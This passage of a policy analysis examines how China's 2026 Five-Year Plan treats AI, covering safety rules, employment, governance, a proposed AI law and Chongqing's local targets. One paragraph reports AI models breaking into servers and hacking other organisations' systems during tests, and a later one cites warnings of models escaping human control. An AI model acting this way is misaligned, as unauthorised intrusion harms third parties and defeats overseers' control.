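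The omission could affect how officials treat the rules in Chapter 14. Chapter 62 binds them more firmly to security tasks than to industrial development tasks. Rules on AI risk could fall under either heading, but their place in the part on Digital China makes it easier to argue that they belong under industrial development, where officials have more leeway. The omission probably doesn't mean the leadership changed its mind over the winter, since the planners had to work from the recommendations and may have just wanted a shorter sentence.

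### Jobs gained and jobs lost

Chapter 13 calls for strengthening the "job-creation effect" (就业创造效应) of AI. The same sentence includes a national campaign to improve people's digital skills, which suggests that officials expect new work to go to people who can use the technology. Chapter 41, on employment, is more cautious. It calls for a comprehensive response to the effects on jobs of "changes in the external environment" and of new technologies such as AI. The quoted phrase covers trade disputes, so the drafters grouped AI with a problem that already reduces orders for Chinese factories.

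The two chapters can both be right, because AI may create as many jobs as it destroys and still harm a translator in Chengdu who cannot take a new job maintaining robots in Shenzhen. The plan does not estimate how many jobs AI will create or destroy. Its employment target, an urban unemployment rate below 5.5%, covers job losses from every cause.

The most practical measure is in Box 18, which says the government will build a "survey mechanism" (EUCLERA's translation) for AI's impact on employment and step up support for keeping jobs, retraining workers and finding them new work. The survey matters because China's economy already suffers from weak demand, and ordinary unemployment figures can't show whether a company stopped hiring graduates because it replaced them with software or because it has fewer customers.

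In Chapter 41, the government also promises to assess how major policies and projects affect employment. If these assessments covered AI Plus, ministries would have to consider job losses before pushing a technology into an industry, but the chapter does not give AI Plus as an example. Officials are to fund retraining by combining employment subsidies with money from the unemployment insurance funds, and by paying training subsidies directly to companies and trainees. These measures are for workers in general, whatever the reason they lost their jobs.

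Box 10 takes a different approach, steering machines away from jobs that people want by proposing embodied AI for work that is dangerous or short of labour. But a robot that can work in a mine may soon be able to work in a warehouse that has plenty of applicants. Chapter 14 addresses a problem workers already have by calling for closer regulation of online platforms' data, algorithms and rules, so that the platforms, the businesses on them and their workers all benefit. A delivery company's algorithm can set a courier's route, deadline and pay, so regulating it is a form of labour policy.

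Concordia AI's newsletter calls employment "a distinct and prominent concern" of the plan and notes the government announced a separate policy document on AI and jobs earlier in 2026. In November, an NDRC official said the government would monitor AI's effects on employment and provide broad social security for affected workers, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The AI entry in Box 18 promises retraining and help with keeping or finding work, but does not mention social security.

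### A framework for every country

In the last section of Chapter 14, China promises to promote an AI governance framework with broad participation by all countries. The section also calls for an open global AI ecosystem based on equal rights, mutual trust, diversity and shared benefits, and for helping developing countries (the Global South) build AI capacity. The terms "equal rights" and "open" are aimed at American export controls, which deny some countries the best chips, and at the richest democracies, which have often discussed AI rules among themselves.

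Box 10 lists projects for some of this. China would promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, set up an international centre for cooperation on AI applications, and encourage countries to jointly write regulations, technical standards and ethical guidelines. The chapter also proposes exploring "offshore" computing facilities but does not specify who would use them.

AI Safety in China finds no significant shift in this wording, and the most concrete project predates the plan, since China proposed the organisation in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to CCTV's *时政新闻眼* (2026). The government could therefore report progress on one of its promises about AI governance four months after the legislature approved the plan. The organisation's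 influence will depend on whether other countries with advanced AI companies join, and the United States is not among the founders that the broadcaster names.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control at all times and for helping developing countries, to avoid "new historical injustice". He also opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, most likely a reference to the American controls. But China has export controls of its own, and Chapter 22 of the plan promises to improve that system.

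Chinese companies also have a commercial interest in an open ecosystem. Chinese open-source models had 17.1% of global downloads over the previous year, against 15.8% for American ones, according to research by MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, cited by ifeng. A country that learns to use AI with free Chinese models may later pay for Chinese cloud services or equipment. This gives China a reason to offer help, which can still be useful to a government that could not afford to train a model itself.

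China has also dealt directly with the United States on the most serious AI risks. At their summit in September 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Chapter 14 does not mention a bilateral arrangement of this kind.

### Towards an AI law

In March 2026 a general AI law still looked distant. The justice minister, He Rong, promised only to speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields. In its work report, the NPC's Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws, called for "strengthening legislative research" on AI. The wording was almost the same as in 2025, though AI now had its own sentence. Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter that a comprehensive law was not imminent, and expected the legislature to keep adding AI provisions to existing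 laws, as it had done with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

Officials became more definite over the following months. TMTPost's *发改委* (2026), citing the Securities Times, reports that NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said on 31 July that the commission would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law" (人工智能法). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reports that Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for a system's whole life.

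Wang's other proposals, as ifeng reports them, are more detailed than Chapter 14. Companies would get transition periods and guidance to reduce the cost of compliance. Each industry would have its own regulatory sandboxes, developing an idea in Chapter 5. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more carefully and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Officials would regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones.

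Events abroad may explain some of the urgency. Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委* (2026). Wang also called for countries to coordinate their regulation and share warnings about vulnerabilities and risks. ifeng connects the announcement with two American cases. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found that its Claude models had hacked into other organisations' systems three times. Both companies found the problem in testing, which China's 2023 rules do not cover.

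Also in November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of global AI governance that openly discussed loss of control and included a warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay creates no duties for companies, but the Party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, and the five-year plan contains nothing so direct.

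Wang gave no date for a draft law, and the NDRC cannot pass laws. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law, but China still had no unified AI law when Wang spoke.

### How much the safety wording commits China to

Much of Chapter 14 consists of stock phrases. The list of "laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines" appears almost word for word in CCTV's *焦点访谈* (2026), a July television programme. The sequence of monitoring, warning and emergency response closely follows Xi's remarks in April 2025 to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group. The plan uses similar language for very different subjects, such as a monitoring, warning and response mechanism for cross-border money flows and a whole-life safety system for housing. A sceptic can fairly conclude that the drafters applied their usual risk template to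 AI.

The plan's omission of specific dangers supports the sceptic, because people at the same legislative session were discussing them. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a member of the national advisory body, warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Another member, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both men sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Miao Wei, a former industry minister with no such product to sell, proposed an emergency system for AI shared by several ministries, with regular drills. None of this appears in Chapter 14, which also sets no deadline and puts no agency in charge.

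But the Party also uses repetition to show officials that a policy will last. When a phrase from a speech by Xi appears in a five-year plan, regulators have good grounds to ask for staff and money. In its report to the March session, the NDRC called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. Its previous report had only briefly mentioned safety and ethics. The premier's work report included a call for better AI governance, the first in such a report. In its newsletter, Concordia AI also considers general wording sensible in a text that has to stay relevant for five years, and a list of dangers written in early 2026 might well have looked dated by the autumn.

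The plan's wording has the most substance where it builds on existing rules. Companies already file algorithms, label content and submit to assessments, so a promise to "improve" these requirements will probably affect them. The wording has the least substance on loss of control, which officials discuss in speeches and essays but have not turned into published duties for developers. An AI law would show whether that is changing. Companies would notice little difference if it only combined the existing rules on filing and labelling, but it could also put the life-cycle phrase in Chapter 14 into practice by requiring developers to manage risks during training and to report dangerous incidents before release, which China did not require in March 2026.

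## Whether the 2026 text makes AI the foundation of the economy

AI would be a foundation of the economy if other sectors depended on it, not merely if the state promoted it as a sector. An industry can be both. Electricity is a sector with its own investment and jobs, but a steelworks also has to stop when its power fails. AI could therefore be a foundation and still appear in the plan's lists of industries. The claim that it is a foundation would need support from passages in which goals outside AI depend on AI.

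The 2026 plan has a few such passages, nearly all in Part Four. Most of the goals elsewhere in the plan do not involve AI, and words such as "base" and "main driver" are used there for other things. The text supports the smaller claim that AI has gone from a field to develop to a tool for many other fields.

### AI in the lists of industries

In Chapter 15 of the 2021 plan, AI heads the list of emerging digital industries. In the Chinese text of the 2026 plan printed by Hebei Daily, the matching sentence in Chapter 13 names next-generation communications, cloud computing and blockchain, but not AI. AI appears in the next sentence, which promises national centres for AI innovation and bases for testing AI applications.

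AI's removal from the list of industries that includes cloud computing is weak evidence that AI is now considered the foundation of the economy, because big data and cybersecurity were removed too. Both versions of the list also end with 等 ("and so on"), so industries they omit can still receive support.

The plans' other lists of industries changed less. Neither plan names AI among its "strategic emerging industries", although both lists begin with next-generation information technology, which is broad enough to include it. Each plan names one branch of AI among the industries of the future, "brain-like intelligence" in 2021 and embodied AI in 2026. In the list of strategic industries, the "new-energy vehicles" of 2021 became "intelligent connected new-energy vehicles" in 2026. This small edit is better evidence of a change, because the 2026 plan treats intelligent software as part of a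 car.

Chapter 22, on trade and investment, still counts AI among the "emerging industries". Officials also measure it as an industry. NDRC head Zheng Shanjie projects that AI-related industries will have an output of 10 trillion yuan by 2030, equal to about 7% of China's GDP of 140 trillion yuan at the end of the previous plan. Their contribution to GDP would be smaller, because output includes parts and services bought from other companies.

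Both ways of describing AI also appear outside the plan. An August article in China Electronics News (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, discusses how to complete the AI industry's "ecosystem" and also calls AI an "important engine" of "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth through technology and higher productivity.

### Something to develop or a means to something else

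The grammar of each mention shows whether the state is to develop AI or to use it for another purpose. The 30 mentions in the body of the 2026 plan divide fairly evenly:

| Role of AI in the sentence | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Something to develop, teach or trade | 12 | AI theory, text collections for training models, university courses |
| A means of doing something else | 10 | Teaching, government services, supervision of public procurement |
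| Something to regulate, or whose effects the state must manage | 8 | Laws, ownership of AI-generated works, the impact on jobs |

A few of these classifications are debatable. For example, the bases for testing AI applications count here as a means, but they also help the AI industry. Reclassifying two or three mentions would not affect the comparison with 2021, when at most one of the eleven mentions presented AI as a means. That mention is the phrase in Chapter 18 about AI and security, and it counts only if it refers to AI that protects networks. Including the boxes would strengthen the contrast, because most of the 17 mentions in Box 10 concern uses of AI. AI Safety in China, which examined the same 30 body mentions, also finds a shift from AI as a frontier research field to AI as something to deploy in production.

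However, AI can be a means without being a foundation, and the verbs in Chapter 13 mostly describe an aid. The government is to "combine" AI with industry and culture, have it "help" change how schools teach, and use it to "empower" public security. A school can keep teaching when its AI system fails, whereas a steelworks can't keep running without electricity.

The best evidence for the stronger claim is the opening sentence of Part Four, a promise to expand AI Plus and, in EUCLERA's translation, to drive "profound transformations in modes of production and revolutionary advances in productivity". The Chinese word for productivity, 生产力, also means "productive forces". In Marxist theory, which the plan invokes in Chapter 2, the rest of the economy and society ultimately depends on the productive forces. A Party official could therefore read the sentence as a very large claim for AI.

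But that sentence also credits data and "digital-intelligent" technology, and lists both before AI Plus. The wording is also milder than in the State Council's opinions of August 2025, which promised profound changes in the *relations* of production, meaning how people own, work and share the proceeds. The plan replaces "relations" with "modes", which suggests new production methods more than a new social order. The body of the plan also never mentions the opinions' main goal, an "intelligent economy" (智能经济), although the premier used the term in that month's work report. It still uses "digital economy".

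### The chapters that would rest on AI

If other sectors depended on AI, the chapters about those sectors should mention it. Most of them have a passage on new technology, but the drafters used other terms there:

| Chapter of the 2026 plan | What it promises | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 4, traditional industries | Loans for upgrading factories | Digital-intelligent (数智化) |
| 7, infrastructure | Upgrades to transport, energy and water systems | Digital-intelligent |
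| 31, cities | A transformation of the whole city | Digital (数字化) |
| 35, culture | New methods for the cultural industries | Digital-intelligent |
| 38, education | A national strategy | Digital |
| 39, health | A national health system | Digital-intelligent |

The "intelligent" in "digital-intelligent" refers largely to AI, but the term also covers databases, sensors and online forms, so a hospital could satisfy Chapter 39 by sharing test results electronically. Even Chapter 13, which is about AI Plus, uses "digital-intelligent" twelve times, counting headings, and AI nine times. Its title refers to empowering the country with "digital-intelligent technologies".

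Part Four and Box 10 propose uses of AI in farming and care of the elderly, but the chapters on farming and ageing set out their goals without it. Chapter 25, on farming, concentrates on land, seeds and machinery, and gives a target of over 80% for the mechanisation of ploughing, planting and harvesting. Chapter 40, on the ageing population, discusses nursing beds and care insurance.

### AI's rank among the plan's goals

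The first three chapters of the 2026 text, on conditions, principles and objectives, do not mention AI. By itself, this is weak evidence against AI being the foundation of the economy, because the chapters hardly name any technology and refer only in general terms to a "new round of technological revolution" and breakthroughs in "key core technologies". The corresponding chapters of the 2021 plan named some achievements, including crewed spaceflight, supercomputers and quantum information, but not AI.

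Chapter 1 reports the digital economy's share of GDP as an achievement. Chapter 3 promises progress in industrialisation, "informatisation" (an older term for the spread of computers and networks), urbanisation and the modernisation of farming, the same four processes as in the 2021 plan. It also names domestic demand as the "main driver" (主动力) of economic growth, and attributes productivity to scientific and technological progress together with better institutions.

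The indicator table does not mention AI either. It targets a rise of 2 percentage points in the core digital industries' share of GDP in the six years from 2024 to 2030, which is slower than the 2021 plan's target of 2.2 points in five years. But this indicator covers only companies that make digital products and services, so if a furniture factory doubled its output with AI, the digital share of GDP could fall.

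Labour productivity would be a better measure of whether AI has become the economy's foundation, because workers in every industry should produce more if AI becomes essential to their work. The 2026 plan sets a target for productivity to grow faster than GDP, as the 2021 plan did. This target is easy to meet because China's workforce is shrinking, and output per worker grows faster than total output when the number of workers falls. In 2025 productivity grew by 6.1% and GDP by 5%. The target therefore doesn't show how much the planners expect AI to raise productivity.

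The plan's slogans support a similar conclusion. Part Two calls for building China into a "strong country" (强国) in manufacturing, quality, aerospace, transport and cyberspace. Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts, writing in the DigiChina forum, translates the term as "superpower". The full plan uses the term for 16 fields, including tourism and sport, but never for AI. Because the slogans name sectors and areas of national strength, the omission is stronger evidence against AI being a flagship industry than against AI being something that other industries need.

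### What the plan calls a base

The 15th Five-Year Plan uses the word "base" (底座) in its part on digital development. Chapter 12 opens by calling for coordinating computing facilities, models and algorithms, and high-quality data to "build a solid base for digital-intelligent development". Models are a form of AI, so the base includes some AI, but so does the digital-intelligent development it supports. The sentence describes what digital technology needs and doesn't specify how much the rest of the economy depends on that technology.

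The plan's foundation for the economy as a whole is the real economy rather than AI. The title of Part Two includes a pledge to strengthen the "foundations of the real economy" (实体经济根基), and the first sentence of that part places the focus of economic development on the real economy. Advanced manufacturing is to be the "backbone" of the industrial system. The 2021 plan has the same phrase about foundations in the title of its Part Three, and the sentence after that title begins in almost the same words as the 2026 sentence.

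The 2026 plan also moves the real economy up, placing the part on industry before the part on innovation, the reverse of the 2021 order. The part on digital development rose from fifth to fourth, passing the part on the domestic market. The order of parts is only a rough guide to priorities, but these changes suggest that the leadership wants technology to serve manufacturing and does not expect AI to replace manufacturing as the centre of the economy.

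One change in Part Two does favour AI. The industrial system is now to become "smart, green and integrated", with "smart" (智能化) first. In 2021 the equivalent phrase covered only manufacturing and put "smart" second, after "high-end". Part Two alone therefore shows that the state expects all of industry, including steelmaking and shipbuilding, to become more intelligent.

### The 2021 language underneath

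Much of the wording that makes AI look like a foundation closely follows wording in the 2021 plan, where digital technology had the same role. The opening of Part Four in the 2026 plan repeats the phrase "activating the potential of data" word for word from the opening of the 2021 plan's digital part. It also adapts the earlier point that China has the advantage of plentiful data and many settings in which to use it.

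The 2026 text also keeps the 2021 structure. In 2021, the digital part had one chapter each on the economy, society and government, followed by a chapter on rules. In 2026, the first three are the three sections of Chapter 13, and the rules are in Chapter 14. The 2021 chapter on society listed seven areas of public service for digital technology, and the new list has six. Both lists include education, health care, elderly care and employment.

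So the ambition to change the whole economy with one family of technologies is at least five years old. The 2021 plan gave the same grounds for calling digital technology the foundation of the Chinese economy as Chapter 13 now gives for AI. The plan's strategy beyond technology has not changed much either. Pei found the Party recommendations for the two plans "substantively similar".

Two additions go beyond a change of vocabulary. First, Chapter 12 brings together computing power, models and data, which the 2021 plan scattered across chapters on infrastructure and digital technology. This arrangement makes sense only if the drafters expected demand for all three to come from the same source. Second, the 2026 plan includes the use of AI in scientific research, which the 2021 plan did not list among the main uses of digital technology. Research could become dependent on AI if the search for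 new drugs and materials came to rely on models that no team of people could replace. The plan is still cautious about this. Box 10 calls for faster "exploration" of AI-driven research methods, while the chapters on science treat AI as a subject of research rather than a research method.

### How analysts read AI's status

Paul Triolo makes the strongest case that AI's status has changed. In the DigiChina forum, he writes that AI is no longer one priority sector among many but "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". His best evidence is that the plan links AI to science, industry, culture, public services and government, and includes a programme to supply the computing power, algorithms and data those uses require. His description is accurate for Part Four but fits Part Two less well, because Part Two organises industrial policy much as before, into traditional industries,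 emerging industries, services and infrastructure.

Some of Triolo's other evidence suggests that AI is one sector among several rather than the foundation of the economy. He notes that the plan raises embodied AI to the same tier as quantum technology, 6G and nuclear fusion, which places it in a group of promising industries. He also notes that some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Those loans go to technology firms of every kind, so they show strong support for technology in general, but not that it is organised around AI.

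In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa makes the more modest claim that AI has become a key part of the government's ambitions, which is easier to defend. He cites the number of mentions and the separate action plan for AI Plus. He also says the Five-Year Plan frames AI as crucial to strategic competition, with military language about storming fortified positions and winning the "strategic initiative". But "strategic initiative" comes from Chapter 1, which does not mention AI. The language about storming fortified positions seems to come from Chapter 8, which applies it to chips, machine tools and four other fields. AI developers need the chips, but the language is about technological independence in general.

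Chen (2026) takes the opposite view in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a Caixin commentary. Chen finds the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in March 2026. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's website attributes this tone to fear of job losses. According to the summary, 42% of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, subjects that lead to jobs highly exposed to automation. State funding also favours industrial automation over the most advanced research, according to the same summary.

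The text supports this view more than one would expect from the rise from 11 to 52 mentions. AI does not appear in the objectives or indicators, and the wording on general AI in Chapter 12 is cautious. Fear of unemployment is a plausible reason for this restraint, given the plan's two passages on AI and jobs. A simpler explanation is that the State Council had set out an ambitious AI policy seven months earlier, so the drafters could refer to it by name without repeating its boldest goals.

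Caixin's reporters had expected more. In November 2025, after the Party recommendations came out, they described AI as the "linchpin" of the leadership's plan to modernise industry. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS also anticipated a bold plan. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written before the plan was adopted, she argued that Beijing saw AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology (one that many industries can use, such as the steam engine or electricity). She also warned that an "all-in embrace" would not guarantee success.

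The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* offers the reading that best fits the final text. It describes the plan as treating AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizing its broad use over purely frontier research. This explains why AI Plus is so broad while the tone on advanced research is as restrained as Chen finds it. It also allows for an economy that uses AI but does not yet depend on it. Factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but many took decades to rearrange their machines and work around them, and only then did they depend on electricity.

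## What the wording has led to since March 2026

Most of China's AI policy in 2026 was already under way when the legislature approved the plan on 12 March. The State Council had issued its AI Plus opinions seven months earlier, and ministries had followed with instructions for particular industries. The plan's influence is easiest to look for in local documents, where officials cite the policies they follow and choose what to count.

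### How Chongqing turned the policy into numbers

The city government of Chongqing, a very large municipality in south-western China with a big car industry, issued its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), on 31 July 2026. The plan bases its goals on unnamed "relevant national plans" and on the city's own five-year plan. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describe this as the normal pattern, in which each national plan sets off a wave of provincial and local plans with more concrete targets and policies.

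Chongqing's headline goals for 2030 are for the core industries of its "intelligent economy" to exceed 250 billion yuan and for the usage rate of new AI terminals, agents and similar products to exceed 90%. Neither number comes from the 2026 national plan. The 90% goal and the term "intelligent economy" come from the State Council's opinions of August 2025, and the city had already set usage goals in December 2025. In this case, the national plan gave officials a reason to continue an existing policy.

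Chapter 13 of the national plan makes a more specific promise, to build national bases for testing AI applications. Chongqing is building one for recruitment and other human resources services, where developers can train models to analyse jobs and match applicants to them. An earlier draft of the city's plan lists approval for this base among the achievements of 2021–2025, so this promise, too, covers at least one project that officials had approved before the national plan existed.

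Chongqing goes further than the national plan, which only promises to "explore development paths" for general AI (通用人工智能). The city assigns a research institute to develop it, and describes it as AI that can generalise across fields, improve through its own learning and make decisions based on values. That description sounds much more like artificial general intelligence than an ordinary tool with many uses. Chongqing already had an institute devoted to the subject, so it had a good reason to read the national phrase broadly.

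The city's plan has 13 indicators, of which 11 are anticipatory and two are binding. The binding ones require that illegal information make up no more than 5% of training data and that at least 90% of what models generate pass content checks. Neither headline goal has a figure for 2025, and the city still has to set up a statistical system for its intelligent economy.

The earlier draft, the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, shows how much the numbers depend on definitions:

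| Indicator | Draft: 2025 figure and 2030 goal | Final plan: 2025 figure and 2030 goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 89 → 200 | 392 → 1,000 |
| High-quality datasets | 340 → 5,000 | 85 → 5,000 |
| Combined uses of AI Plus | 100 → 300 | 30 → 200 |
| AI computing power (PFLOPS) | 24,000 → 110,000 | 30,000 → 150,000 |
| Size of the industry (yuan) | 21.1 billion → 50 billion | No figure → 250 billion |
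| Chinese replacements for core AI hardware and software | No figure → at least 60% (binding) | Not included |

Both versions describe the same city in the same year, yet the final one lists more than four times as many AI companies and a quarter as many datasets. The goal for the industry grew fivefold because officials switched from measuring the core AI industry to measuring the core industries of the intelligent economy. In the draft, a broader group of core and related AI industries was already worth more than 200 billion yuan. If the final category is about as broad, the 2030 goal requires growth of roughly a quarter at most, which is not especially ambitious for five years.

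The target for replacing foreign technology would have been the city's most demanding commitment, because it was binding and would have affected which chips and software people could buy. The final plan still supports Chinese chips and software but sets no minimum share for them. Officials may have found the share too hard to measure, or worried about the cost to companies that depend on foreign chips.

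The easiest goals to check are those that set a number of institutions. Chongqing wants 50 "AI Plus" factories, 50 schools, 30 hospitals, 15 care homes and five farms, down from 50 in the draft. Meeting the target for schools won't necessarily improve teaching.

### Ministry plans, subsidies and purchasing

The national ministries had also started early. According to the NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), the government had already issued AI Plus documents for ten fields and set up national test bases. For 2026 the commission planned a policy on AI in consumption, AI models for heavy industries such as steel and chemicals, and further work on the national computing network. It submitted the report to the legislature on 5 March, the same day as the draft five-year plan, so these tasks were not a response to the plan. After the plan came out, the US-China Business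 Council still expected the detailed drafts for sectors and provinces in the following months, according to its *China's Industrial Policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

A consumer subsidy programme that isn't about AI could help China reach the 90% usage goal if subsidised phones count as intelligent terminals. In 2025 the government provided 300 billion yuan for the programme, mainly to support weak demand, and people used it to buy more than 91 million phones and other digital products. The NDRC set aside another 250 billion yuan for 2026, for cars, household appliances, and digital and smart products.

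Preferences for Chinese technology also predate the plan. Charles Sun, writing in the DigiChina forum in March 2026, describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% discount when public bodies compare bids. A Chinese server priced at 100,000 yuan would be treated as costing 80,000 and would beat an equally good foreign server priced at 90,000. Sun also cites reports of energy subsidies that cut power costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese AI chips. By then Alibaba Cloud had shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and was serving over 400 clients from clusters built with Chinese chips.

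The 2026 plan supports these preferences by calling for the government to buy more Chinese innovations. This should make the preferences harder for a future finance official to abandon. Sun points out the risk that, through them, the state is subsidising the wrong technical choices. A hospital that buys a slower Chinese system because of the discount will have to use it for years.

Bank lending comes closest to an immediate response to the plan, since the push for more technology loans that Paul Triolo describes in the same forum began in March. But lending to smaller technology firms had already grown before then, and investors were also funding AI before the plan. The chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax all went public in late 2025 or early 2026, and a national venture capital fund that invests in AI, among other fields, started work in 2025.

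Chongqing offers smaller kinds of help, such as computing vouchers for companies that rent computing power to train or run models. Its government also wants banks to develop "computing loans" and to accept algorithms, intellectual property and rights to use data as collateral. Young AI companies often own little else, but a bank would struggle to sell an outdated algorithm if the borrower failed.

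The city's plan gives no budget for the vouchers, and money is short. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission report that China's general public budget revenue fell in 2025, for the first time in over thirty years outside the pandemic. They also note that local governments have large unproductive debts and limited power to raise revenue. A poor city can copy the national wording on AI but may not be able to pay for the policies that go with it.

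### How many people use AI

By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI. Wang Sibei (2026) reports these estimates in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, citing the China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that surveys internet use. The most common use is asking questions, which about 76% of users do. People used AI assistants and office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier.

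Growth was fast before the plan too. The NDRC counted over 600 million users of large models at the end of 2025, and average daily requests to these models rose thirtyfold that year. The two bodies may define a user differently, so the difference of about 100 million is only a rough guide to growth in the first half of 2026.

The State Council's 90% goal is for devices and agents, so the rate of just over 50% can't be compared with it. That rate also doesn't cover businesses. Among larger manufacturers, adoption was just over 30%.

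China's AI computing power reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Wang Sibei. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. Capacity therefore nearly tripled from about 790 EFLOPS a year earlier. Chongqing's goal of a fivefold increase by 2030 looks modest by comparison, although the city counts only computing power that a shared platform can assign to users.

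*Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports that China put its first all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 AI chips into operation. In the five-year plan, the government had only promised to study whether to build very large clusters. It didn't define "very large", so it may have meant even larger ones. The builders of a project this big must have ordered chips and prepared a site well before March. The June figures cover less than four months after the plan's approval, too little time to separate its effects from a boom that had already begun.

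### Whether plan priorities predict outcomes

Earlier plans have a longer record. In *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?*, Cen, Fos and Jiang (2024) studied the plans that took effect in 2001, 2006, 2011 and 2016. They matched records of about 1.6 million American business sites with those of 1.1 million Chinese manufacturing firms, and compared industries the plans encouraged with those they did not.

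In the five years after a plan named an industry, output in the same American industry fell by 3.6%, employment by 5.1% and investment by 6.1%, according to the 2025 version of the study by Cen, Fos and Jiang. In China, employment, investment and output in the targeted industries rose by 12 to 15% within one plan period. Jiang gave these figures to the South China Morning Post (Ma, *China's 5-year plans significantly impact American factories, US study says*).

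This is good evidence that plan priorities matter, but it does not show that a mention alone has an effect. Cen and colleagues counted an industry as encouraged only if it appeared in a plan and then received an above-median increase in subsidies. They also did not test whether an industry with 52 mentions does better than one with 11.

The findings for China are harder to interpret than those for the United States. American investors lowered their valuations of the affected companies only after each plan appeared, which suggests the plans surprised them. But Chinese planners may choose industries that are about to grow anyway, in which case the plan would not be the cause of the growth. The matched records also end in 2013 and cover only manufacturing, whereas much of AI Plus concerns software and services.

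*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to read 3 million documents issued by central, provincial and city governments between 2000 and 2022, and identified about 770,000 industrial policies. It then compared these policies with data on firms, and found that firms in targeted industries received more subsidies, tax deductions and finance, and that more new firms entered those industries. The link between the policies and productivity was "mixed and tenuous".

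According to Stanford FSI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*, government subsidies and cheap land were associated with more new firms and more investment, while support for research, industrial clusters and equity investment was more strongly linked to productivity. These are correlations, and a government may give research support to firms that were already improving. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and cover every kind of industrial policy, not just five-year plans.

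If AI follows the same pattern, the policy will probably produce many more AI companies and data centres. It is less certain to achieve the main purpose of AI Plus, which is to make places like furniture factories and clinics more productive.

Even with perfect data, researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of one plan. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) notes that Chinese schemes are often obscured by abstract slogans, refer to one another and extend earlier policies. All of this is true of AI Plus. If Chongqing meets its 90% goal in 2030, a researcher could credit the 2026 plan, the State Council's opinions, the city's own policies or better phones.

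Whether a target is binding may predict results better than how often a plan mentions its subject. The annual plan for 2025 had 61 indicators, and the NDRC reports that the country met all 15 binding ones. The six that fell short were all anticipatory. The commission is assessing its own work, and it may choose binding targets that it expects to meet. Still, the record gives little reason to treat 52 mentions of AI as a substitute for a binding target. The five-year plan sets no binding or anticipatory target for AI.

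### Two cases from the 2021 plan

The 2021 plan called for companies to play a larger part in innovation, and the 2026 plan devotes a chapter to the same aim. The underlying problem, Ben Murphy explains in the DigiChina forum, is that discoveries often fail to become products. State-run universities and institutes make a larger share of China's scientific breakthroughs than their counterparts do in the United States, but companies know better what customers will buy.

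The new chapter's remedies are more specific than those in the 2021 plan. Companies would have more say in decisions about national research projects. Leading firms on state-funded projects would also have more freedom to choose their technical approach, their partners and how they spend the money. Murphy wonders how this will work in practice, for example who will decide which companies get data from state-funded research.

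Official figures support the view that the problem persists. Spending on basic research rose by 11.1% in 2025, but its share of all research spending still missed the annual target. The NDRC mainly blames pressure on companies, which became cautious about basic research or postponed it. Its explanation shows that repeating a call can achieve little when companies are short of money, but it covers only basic research and doesn't show that companies failed to innovate in general.

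Solar power went the other way. The 2021 plan promised to expand wind and solar power greatly but set no target for solar capacity. In the same forum, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University gives the amount that China then added each year:

| Year | New solar capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 55 |
| 2022 | 88 |
| 2023 | 216 |
| 2024 | 278 |
| 2025 | 315 |

The total is about 950 gigawatts, which nobody could have inferred from the plan. Wallace says Chinese plans on clean energy tend to "under promise, over deliver". He finds the 2026 plan disappointingly conservative too, but hopes the results will again exceed the plan.

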